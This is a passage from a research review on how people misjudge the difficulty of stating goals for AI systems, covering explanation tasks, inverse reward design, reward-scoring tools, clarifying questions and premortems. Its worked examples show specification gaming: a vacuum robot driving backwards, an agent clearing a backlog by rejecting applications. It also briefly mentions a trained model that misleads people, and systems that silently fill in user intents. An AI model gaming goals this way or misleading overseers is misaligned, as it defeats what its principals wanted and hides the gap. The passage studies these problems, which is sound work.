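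Lowering students' sense that they understood ChatGPT did not make them less willing to submit its text, although before the task those who thought they understood it better had been more willing to do so (a correlation of 0.40). The warning did not make them less willing either, and it made them feel that they understood ChatGPT more. The study is closer to AI than studies of everyday objects such as zippers, but whether to cheat is largely a moral question, and a student can know exactly how a language model works and still want to submit its text.

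Elsayed and Verheyen also describe a 2021 experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which the task was closer to predicting a machine's behaviour. Participants played lenders on a website and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's estimate of the risk. After writing down how they thought the system made its predictions, most reported understanding it less well than before.

### Whether the doubt is deserved

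Lower confidence is an improvement only if the person was too confident. Suppose three officials each write an instruction for an AI agent, and the instructions work three, six and nine times out of ten. Each official forecasts seven successes, so their errors are four, one and two. If explaining lowers every forecast to five, the errors become two, one and four. The average error stays the same because the official with the worst instruction has become more accurate, while the one with the best has lost justified confidence.

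A smaller drop, to six, would have lowered the average error slightly, but the forecast for the best instruction would still have become less accurate. Explaining would be a better correction if people with worse instructions lost more confidence. Wilson's thesis offers some evidence on whether people who give worse explanations of devices lose more confidence. In her first experiment, with 69 students, coders counted the causal links (statements that one part acts on another) in each explanation. Self-ratings fell further after explanations with fewer links, which suggests that the doubt was partly justified. In the first session of the second experiment, however, the number of links no longer mattered in her best model, while students' own sense of how complete their explanations were still did. People's doubts may therefore depend more on how good their explanation seemed to them than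 on how good it was.

Levy goes further, arguing that people can be justified in supporting a policy they can't explain, because their support rests on the testimony of others. Hardly anyone understands immunology, manufacturing and public health well enough to work out alone whether a vaccination programme is a good idea, so most people rely on experts. When someone fails to explain how vaccines work, they learn nothing about whether those experts are reliable, so they have no reason to become less sure.

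He thinks people lose confidence anyway because they believe a responsible person works things out for herself. He doubts that they actually form opinions this way, since someone's politics predict her views on many unrelated policies, which would be odd if she had studied how each one works. Making such people feel ignorant can lead them to give up beliefs they were right to hold, and he worries that someone could do this deliberately.

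The objection is strong for vaccines but weaker for flat taxes, where people on both sides rely on testimony from their own party and can't all be right. Levy accepts that expert judgement is unreliable in some fields, but he points out that explaining lowers confidence in the reliable ones too. Evidence that explaining makes people defer to experts would partly answer him, since he recommends deferring to the right people, but the fifth study by Meyers and colleagues leaves open whether it has that effect.

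With AI goals, the value of asking for an explanation depends on which part of the task a person is unsure of. No expert can tell an official what she wants from an agent that handles benefit claims. But an engineer may know how the agent usually responds to a certain wording, so it may be sensible for her to use the engineer's wording even if she can't explain it. An explanation task that made her replace that wording with her own would leave her worse off.

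### An explanation task for AI goals

Nobody appears to have tested an explanation task in which people trace how their own instruction leads to a machine's behaviour. The draft below adapts the usual instructions for explaining a device. Before starting, the writer forecasts in how many of ten typical cases the system will do what she wants, and she forecasts again at the end. In between, she answers this:

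> Describe what the system will do with your instruction, from its first action to its last. For each action, name the words in the instruction that lead to it and say what it will change. If an action depends on something you haven't written down, say how the system would get that information. Don't explain why you want the result.

Take an official who writes to an AI agent, "Clear the backlog of housing applications by Friday." Her answer might look like this.

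| Action she expects | Words that lead to it | What she notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent opens the waiting applications | "backlog of housing applications" | Some are waiting for a document from the applicant, and she hasn't said whether they count |
| It checks each one against the rules | None | The rules changed in March, and both versions are on the server |
| It decides the simple cases | "Clear" | Rejecting or closing every application would also clear the backlog |
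| It sends difficult cases to a caseworker | None | That could take longer than Friday |

When people are asked how something works, they often write about why they favour it. The middle column is meant to prevent this, since an official can't fill it with reasons for wanting shorter queues. The last sentence of the prompt serves the same purpose, though some people will probably ignore it.

The prompt is deliberately limited to words and actions, and leaves out what happens inside the model. Even the developers of a large language model couldn't fully explain that. If the task required a full explanation, everyone would fail, including people whose instructions work well, and the lower forecasts would be weak evidence about the instructions.

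The main weakness of asking people to explain is that they trace the behaviour they expect. The programmer with the robot vacuum cleaner could have traced every step of careful forward driving, named the reward behind each one, and found no gap. The official noticed that "clear" could mean "reject" only because she happened to stop at that word. Tracing should therefore reveal missing information better than it reveals unwanted ways of satisfying the goal.

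### What officials and the public might do

None of these experiments tested officials or had anyone state a goal for an AI system, so the following expectations are inferences. Officials who trace an instruction will probably feel less sure of it. Their position is unlikely to protect them from the illusion, because feeling powerful made little difference in Körner and colleagues' studies. It is unknown whether their second forecasts would be more accurate. An official whose instruction was fine may also waste time rewriting it.

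The doubt seems to fade a little within a week, so an agency would do better to use the task just before someone issues an instruction than in an annual training course. It should also have that person trace the instruction before asking a chatbot to do it, because a polished trace from a chatbot could leave them more confident but no better informed. They may also pay more attention to a technical adviser after the task, but the evidence for that is too weak to base a procedure on.

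Members of the public who try to explain how an AI system follows instructions will most likely say they understand it less. They will probably keep using it as before, as the students did with ChatGPT, and their opinions about AI policy may not change either. If Sloman and Vives are right, people might become more moderate about practical questions, such as how often a company should test its models, but not about whether a machine should ever decide who gets custody of a child. Many AI policies are also new enough that people may not yet associate them with a party, which on the same account would make opinions easier to change now than in ten years. In the Hong Kong study, however, the people who explained held more extreme views, and a government that asked citizens to explain a contested AI law to calm the debate could get the same result.

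## Testing the stated goal and asking questions as a correction

Someone who checks her own instruction step by step will mostly find gaps in the course of events she already had in mind. To find other gaps, she needs a situation she hasn't pictured or a question she hasn't asked herself. Researchers have built tools that supply both. When testing them, they usually measured whether the goal improved, and seldom whether the person who wrote it got a better idea of how hard it was to state.

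### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers will get reward functions wrong. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has lawns and dirt paths in mind, but the robot then comes across lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, but one that did would have produced the same driving on lawns and paths, so the omission is no evidence that she thinks lava is fine.

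Inverse reward design turns this reasoning into a formula. It gives a probability to each reward *i* that the author might have intended, given the reward *w* that she wrote and the environment *M* that she wrote it for:

*P*(*i* | *w*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*i*) × exp(*β* × *V*(*w*, *i*)) / *Z*(*i*).

*P*(*i*) is how plausible *i* was beforehand, and *V*(*w*, *i*) is how well the behaviour that *w* leads to in *M* scores under *i*. *β* is larger when the robot assumes a more competent author. *Z*(*i*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so *w* is strong evidence for *i* only if most of the alternatives would have led to behaviour that scores lower under *i*.

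The programmer whose vacuum cleaner drove backwards might have intended any of three rewards. All give a point per metre, but one subtracts five points for each front hit, as he wrote, one subtracts five for any hit, and one ignores hits. He pictured only forward driving, where his rule leads to 80 careful metres, worth 80 points under all three rewards. If he hadn't cared about hits, he could have had 100 points by writing the rule that ignores them. Assuming that he could have written any of the three, that they were equally plausible beforehand, and that *β* is 0.1, the probabilities of what he intended are 44% for front hits, 44% for any hit and 11% for ignoring hits. His rule shows that he dislikes collisions, but it is no evidence about rear ones.

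The robot still has to choose a way of driving.

| Way of driving | If only front hits count | If any hit counts | If hits don't count | Weighted average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forwards, fast | 70 | 70 | 100 | 73 | 70 |
| Forwards, careful | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Backwards, fast | 100 | 70 | 100 | 87 | 70 |

A robot that maximised the average would still drive backwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have their robot choose the option with the best worst case, which here is to drive forward carefully.

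Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The engineer's maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, while the later maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when nobody had built them a lava detector. No people took part, and in the simpler tests a program picked the written reward at random. They concede that such a robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold.

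A more serious limit for the present question is that the formula assumes the written reward works well in the environment its author had in mind. Inverse reward design is therefore better suited to an author who forgot something than to one who miscalculated. About half the trained people in the study by Booth and colleagues wrote a reward that failed in some of the layouts it was meant for. Given the rule that keeps the agent at the water forever, the formula would count standing at the water as evidence of what the participant wanted.

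The engineer also learns nothing from this method, because she sees her robot go round the lava and has no reason to think that her reward left lava out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using their method well, and later work from the same laboratory did something similar.

### Showing experts the awkward cases

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same kind of probabilities to decide what to show the author next. Their program looks for the environment in which her next answer would tell it most about what she intended. Formally, it maximises

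*H*(now) − expected *H*(after her answer),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the candidate rewards. A room where the vacuum cleaner can only go forwards would be useless for telling the two 44% candidates apart. A room where it can reverse would separate them at once, and would also show the programmer his mistake.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution tried the method over Zoom. They had to write a reward function to get a simulated car into the leftmost lane, past other cars and traffic cones, by balancing features such as speed and distance from other vehicles. After ten minutes of practice, they designed rewards over four rounds, with a new traffic scene each time. The program chose each scene by the method being tested, at random, or by how close the other cars and cones were. The paper gives a total of 36 designs, counting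 rounds, methods and starting points.

He and Dragan then ran the designs in new scenes and counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. Rewards written using scenes the program chose led to the fewest violations on average. In a separate test with simulated designers, the method's advantage was statistically significant. For the experts, the paper reports only the lower average, and 36 designs from one institution are weak evidence.

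The crowded scenes revealed little, probably because the experts' earlier designs had already dealt with crowding, so the car handled them. One of the scenes that exposed a flaw was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed. In other such scenes, it narrowly missed something without breaking any of the seven rules. This seems important for how people judge rewards they wrote themselves. Someone testing her own reward will naturally think of the hardest-looking case, and if it goes well, she may become confident for a bad reason.

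The experts watched their own designs drive through the proposed scenes and rated the results, so they certainly saw failures. An expert who has just watched her car crash on an empty road presumably trusts her next reward a bit less. But He and Dragan didn't ask the experts to predict how often their rewards would fail, so the study shows that the goals improved but not how often the experts expected them to fail. The method also can't expose a flaw that appears only in situations missing from the simulator, so someone still has to think of including hazards such as lava.

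### One environment at a time

The 2018 study by Ratner and colleagues addressed a different problem: a designer who adjusts her reward to fix one environment often breaks it in another, and she can go back and forth for a long time. They let people write a separate reward for each environment, then used inverse reward design to find a common one. The program multiplies the evidence from each written reward, so a candidate for the intended reward is plausible only if it fits what the person wrote for every environment.

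Thirty people designed rewards one environment at a time in a grid world, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. Everyone also used the usual method of designing one reward for all the environments together. Ratner and colleagues measured regret, which is how far the resulting behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour in new environments. On average across both tasks, working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. People also found it easier. In the grid world, their average rating for speed and ease was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for the usual method.

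Everyone in the grid study did the separate rewards first, so any benefit from practice would have gone to the usual method. A bigger limitation is that participants could see the path they were supposed to produce. They had to find numbers for a goal someone else had chosen, so the results provide little evidence about people who also have to work out the goal.

Three further studies, with 80 people each, tested when the method helps. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds, the trade-offs were easy anyway, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

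Here a feeling of ease went along with better performance, unlike in Rani and colleagues' comparison of goals and rewards. But the ease came from working on smaller problems. Someone who has written five rewards that each work may feel she has specified the task, even though a program did the hardest part, reconciling them. Nobody asked participants how well they expected the combined reward to work, or how well they would manage without the program.

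### A score for how well a reward fits

Training an agent to test a reward is slow, and the result depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person ranks some examples of behaviour from best to worst, and a program ranks the same examples by their total reward. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

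*σ* = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*)).

*P* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's. Perfect agreement gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

In their example, a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above a parked car, though most people would rather it stayed parked. Four kinds of behaviour make six pairs. The reward function's ranking and the human ranking agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so *σ* is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in published driving rewards, and comparing the rankings reveals it before anyone has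 trained a car.

Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners tested the score in the food-and-water grid where Booth and colleagues had found many invalid rewards. They first studied a ranking of 12 runs, supposedly made by an expert in the task. Then, from each pair of reward functions, they had to pick the one that better fitted the expert's preferences. Each person made four choices under each of three conditions. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward ate more.

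| What participants saw | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| The same, with the score | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| The same, with the score and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing, while three chose correctly every time. The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant. The time saved was not, and it leaves out the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

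These are large effects for so small a trial, but there was no human expert. The researchers had ranked the 12 runs by the task metric itself, so the score nearly matched the correct answers, and a participant could do well by picking the higher number without understanding either reward. In a vote at the end, 91% said that one of the conditions with the score had best improved their understanding of the reward functions. They may have been right, but nobody tested them afterwards without the score, and the zipper experiments are a reason not to trust a feeling of better understanding without such a test. Muslimani and colleagues did ask how confident people were in their choices, but they treat this as part of the experience of using the tool and don't compare it with how many choices were right.

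Participants in this trial also chose between rewards rather than writing them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) includes a study in which practitioners write rewards for a simulated lunar lander while they can see the score.

The score needs more human rankings in some tasks than in others. In the grid, scores based on 12 runs correlated at 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which concerns a racing game, the score became a reliable guide only when it was computed from enough human preferences. The researchers had collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, and concluded that the score had probably done little for their results. An author with too few comparisons would still see a precise-looking number and could easily trust it too much.

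### Machines that ask

Most people who state goals in words won't rank a dozen runs, but they may be willing to answer a few questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which e-mail addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some of the 388 participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. The model then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

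Interviews did better than written paragraphs in six of the ten comparisons by one measure, and in seven by one that also counts speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, although the difference for stealing bread wasn't significant. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. The model is now outdated, so the size of the advantage matters less than what we can learn from the paragraphs about the people who wrote them.

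For e-mail addresses, the paragraphs made the model's predictions slightly worse than no information did, though that may be noise. But one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A single example was enough to show that this short, clear rule didn't match the participant's own judgment. Participants also reported that the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is the closest thing to evidence in these trials that participants noticed how much they had left out, though a person can notice new considerations without concluding that her next attempt will have gaps too.

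Each question takes the user time to read and answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's value as the best result the assistant can expect with the answer, minus the best it can expect without it. Suppose a robot clearing the table can't tell whether some papers are homework or rubbish, both are equally likely, and getting it right is worth 10 points. Guessing earns 5 points on average and knowing earns 10, so the question is worth 5. If the robot is equally unsure about the order of the plates in the dishwasher, but getting that right is worth only 1 point, asking is worth half a point, and the family will soon tire of such questions.

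An assistant can't compute these values exactly, so M R and colleagues trained one to ask valuable questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 of the details, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questioned a simulated user and was rewarded for the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. With one question per hidden detail and a patient simulated user, that share rose from 28% before training to 78% after. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, training made almost no difference (15% before and 14% after), so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guessing.

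Then 76 people used the assistant in a preregistered study. In each of six rounds, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for an image that would match it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, and the participant could stop whenever she liked. She saw an image only after the questions ended. Half the rounds used the trained assistant, and the other half used the same model without the training.

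| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The final images matched the photographs more closely with the trained assistant, which asked fewer but longer questions. The gains were small on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. They were absent when people answered no questions or only one, which fits the idea that the answers caused the improvement. In tests with simulated users, when the researchers let the trained assistant decide when to stop asking, it stopped too soon, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower.

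People left things out even though the photograph was in front of them the whole time, so they can't have forgotten what they wanted for more than a moment. They may not have noticed some details or thought them worth mentioning, or they may have saved themselves the typing because they knew the assistant would ask. Only the first two would be misjudgements, and the study can't separate them from the third because nobody asked participants, before the questions began, how closely their first request would match. That would have taken one extra question per round. The trial shows that questions improve a goal, but it doesn't show whether they improve anyone's estimate of how hard the goal is to specify.

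### Wants that don't exist yet

The photograph was a fixed target, and so was the path in the study by Ratner and colleagues, but real goals often have no fixed target. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers about interactive AI systems and sorts the systems by what they assume about what the user wants. Part of its taxonomy covers details that a request leaves open and distinguishes cases that look identical in writing. The examples below are invented.

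| Kind of gap | Someone asks a robot to clear the table | What is likely to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underexpressed: she has a definite want and hasn't conveyed it | The nut-free portion must stay separate | A question, or an example that reminds her |
| Indeterminate: she has no settled want but would reject some outcomes | She has never considered whether old drawings may go in the bin | Alternatives she can compare |
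| Underconstrained: any reasonable choice will do | She doesn't mind which shelf the glasses go on | Letting the robot choose |

Ram and colleagues point out that a follow-up question may help someone say what she already wants, or help her find out what she wants. The participant who accepted the .edu address may have forgotten about universities when he wrote his rule, or he may have had no view on them until he saw the address, and in either case he would have written the same rule and given the same answer.

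Inverse reward design assumes that there is an intended reward for the robot to infer. If the person stating the goal hasn't formed a preference about some case, the formula still assigns probabilities to the candidate rewards, but none of them is what she had in mind. Even so, she can misjudge how hard her goal is to specify. For example, a person with no view about old drawings may expect to be happy with whatever the robot does with them, and then be furious about what it does with one.

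Questions may also create the preferences they seem to discover. Li and colleagues found no such effect when they compared how people judged the test cases after an interview and after writing a paragraph. That result is reassuring about interviews pushing everyone's judgments in the same direction, but the comparison wouldn't reveal interviews that pushed different people in different directions. The taxonomy also suggests a reason not to judge people by how much their requests leave out. Some of what a request leaves open is underconstrained, and leaving it open is not a mistake.

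### Colleagues who try to break it

Other people can supply the missing situations without any software. The Alignment Research Center described a game for this in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to tell people what it knows. A builder proposes a way to train the model. A breaker then describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a model that misleads people. The builder changes or drops the proposal, and they repeat the process.

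The same game works for a household instruction. The builder writes, "Clear the table and don't throw anything away." The breaker has the robot put the dirty plates in a wardrobe. The builder then names the dishwasher for the plates and the fridge for the leftovers, and the breaker has the robot tip all the leftovers into one box, nuts included. The game suits the task better than explaining does, since the breaker isn't committed to the behaviour the author expects. But the choice of breaker matters, because he'll think of the box only if he knows that someone is allergic to nuts.

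There seems to be no controlled trial of the game, either in alignment research or for ordinary instructions. The closest thing to a record is a contest in early 2022, when the centre invited outsiders to act as builders. It received 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32, but none solved the problem. The centre had picked a problem it thought was hard and didn't record how confident the builders were, so we can't tell from the contest whether they had underestimated it.

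The game can also overstate difficulty, because a breaker who may use any conceivable situation will nearly always win. Allowing any situation is sensible when a single failure could be a catastrophe. But an author who loses ten rounds about clearing her dinner table may conclude that a robot can't do the job, even if it would have put the plates in the dishwasher on 99 evenings in 100. To get a useful estimate, the players would have to say how often each failure is likely to happen.

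The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, is milder and takes less time. Before a project starts, its leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Team members spend a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then take turns reading them out and look for ways to strengthen the plan. Because everyone is already assuming the project failed, a junior colleague can mention a weakness without seeming disloyal.

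Klein supported the method with experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They had people explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or uncertain. Setting an event in the past made little difference, but treating it as certain led to longer explanations with more concrete episodes. This is decent support for telling a team that the project *has* failed, though longer explanations aren't necessarily more accurate.

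In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by having 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Confidence in the plan fell more after a premortem than after listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. So the premortem does change people's estimates, which nobody has shown for the reward-design tools. The study couldn't show whether the estimates became more accurate, because nobody knew how well the plan would have worked. People who have just been asked to imagine a disaster will probably lose confidence in good plans too, as Dev did after writing a good reward function. If the plan were an instruction for an AI system, a team could check the estimates by running the instruction, but no such trial seems to exist.

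### Repairs that nobody notices

When a model fills the gaps in a user's requests without telling her, she may mistake the better results for her own skill. A tool that repairs goals carries the same risk. If four in ten of her instructions work as written and the tool repairs half of the rest, she will come to expect seven successes in ten. That is correct with the tool but three too many without it, as she will find out when she moves to a system without the tool or meets a case it can't repair.

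How much harm this belief does depends on how a person uses it. Most people always have a spell-checker, so overestimating their own spelling does little harm. The same may be true of an official who writes instructions for one AI agent all year and overestimates how well she specifies goals. The belief is more harmful if she uses her record to decide how much checking a new system needs, or if the agent is good at catching common omissions but poor at catching rare, serious ones, because her experience would then consist mostly of the common ones.

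None of the trials measured this effect, but several of the tools have features that would produce it. The robot that avoids the lava gives no sign that anything was missing. In the study by M R and colleagues, participants saw the image but not the final description that the assistant had written from their answers, so they couldn't compare it with their own request. Ram and colleagues describe systems that fill in whatever a user left open, sometimes without the user's knowledge, and note that systems rarely keep track of who contributed what. They also cite work on what they call induced intents, where people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. Students who asked a chatbot about zippers then overrated how well they could explain them, which suggests that help can inflate confidence, although explaining a zipper is a different task from stating a goal.

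Clarifying questions are less worrying, because each one shows the person making the request that she left something open. But the better assistant in the photograph study needed fewer answers. Someone who judges how much she left out by the number of questions would think her request was more complete after using the better assistant, even though only the assistant's questions had improved.

An obvious remedy is to show authors their original statement next to the repaired one, with the additions marked. This is easy to do, but they may not read it, and a long list of trivial additions could hide the one that matters. The list could also make them too pessimistic if most of the additions concern details they didn't care about.

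An experiment could compare repairing a goal silently with showing its author the changes. Everyone would write instructions for an AI agent, and a tool would repair them in the same way, but only half the people would see what had changed. Then everyone would write a new instruction without the tool and predict how many of ten cases would go well. If the people who hadn't seen the changes predicted more successes but did no better, the silent repairs would have led them to overestimate their own skill. If the people who had seen the changes also wrote better instructions, they would have learned something from having their goals corrected.
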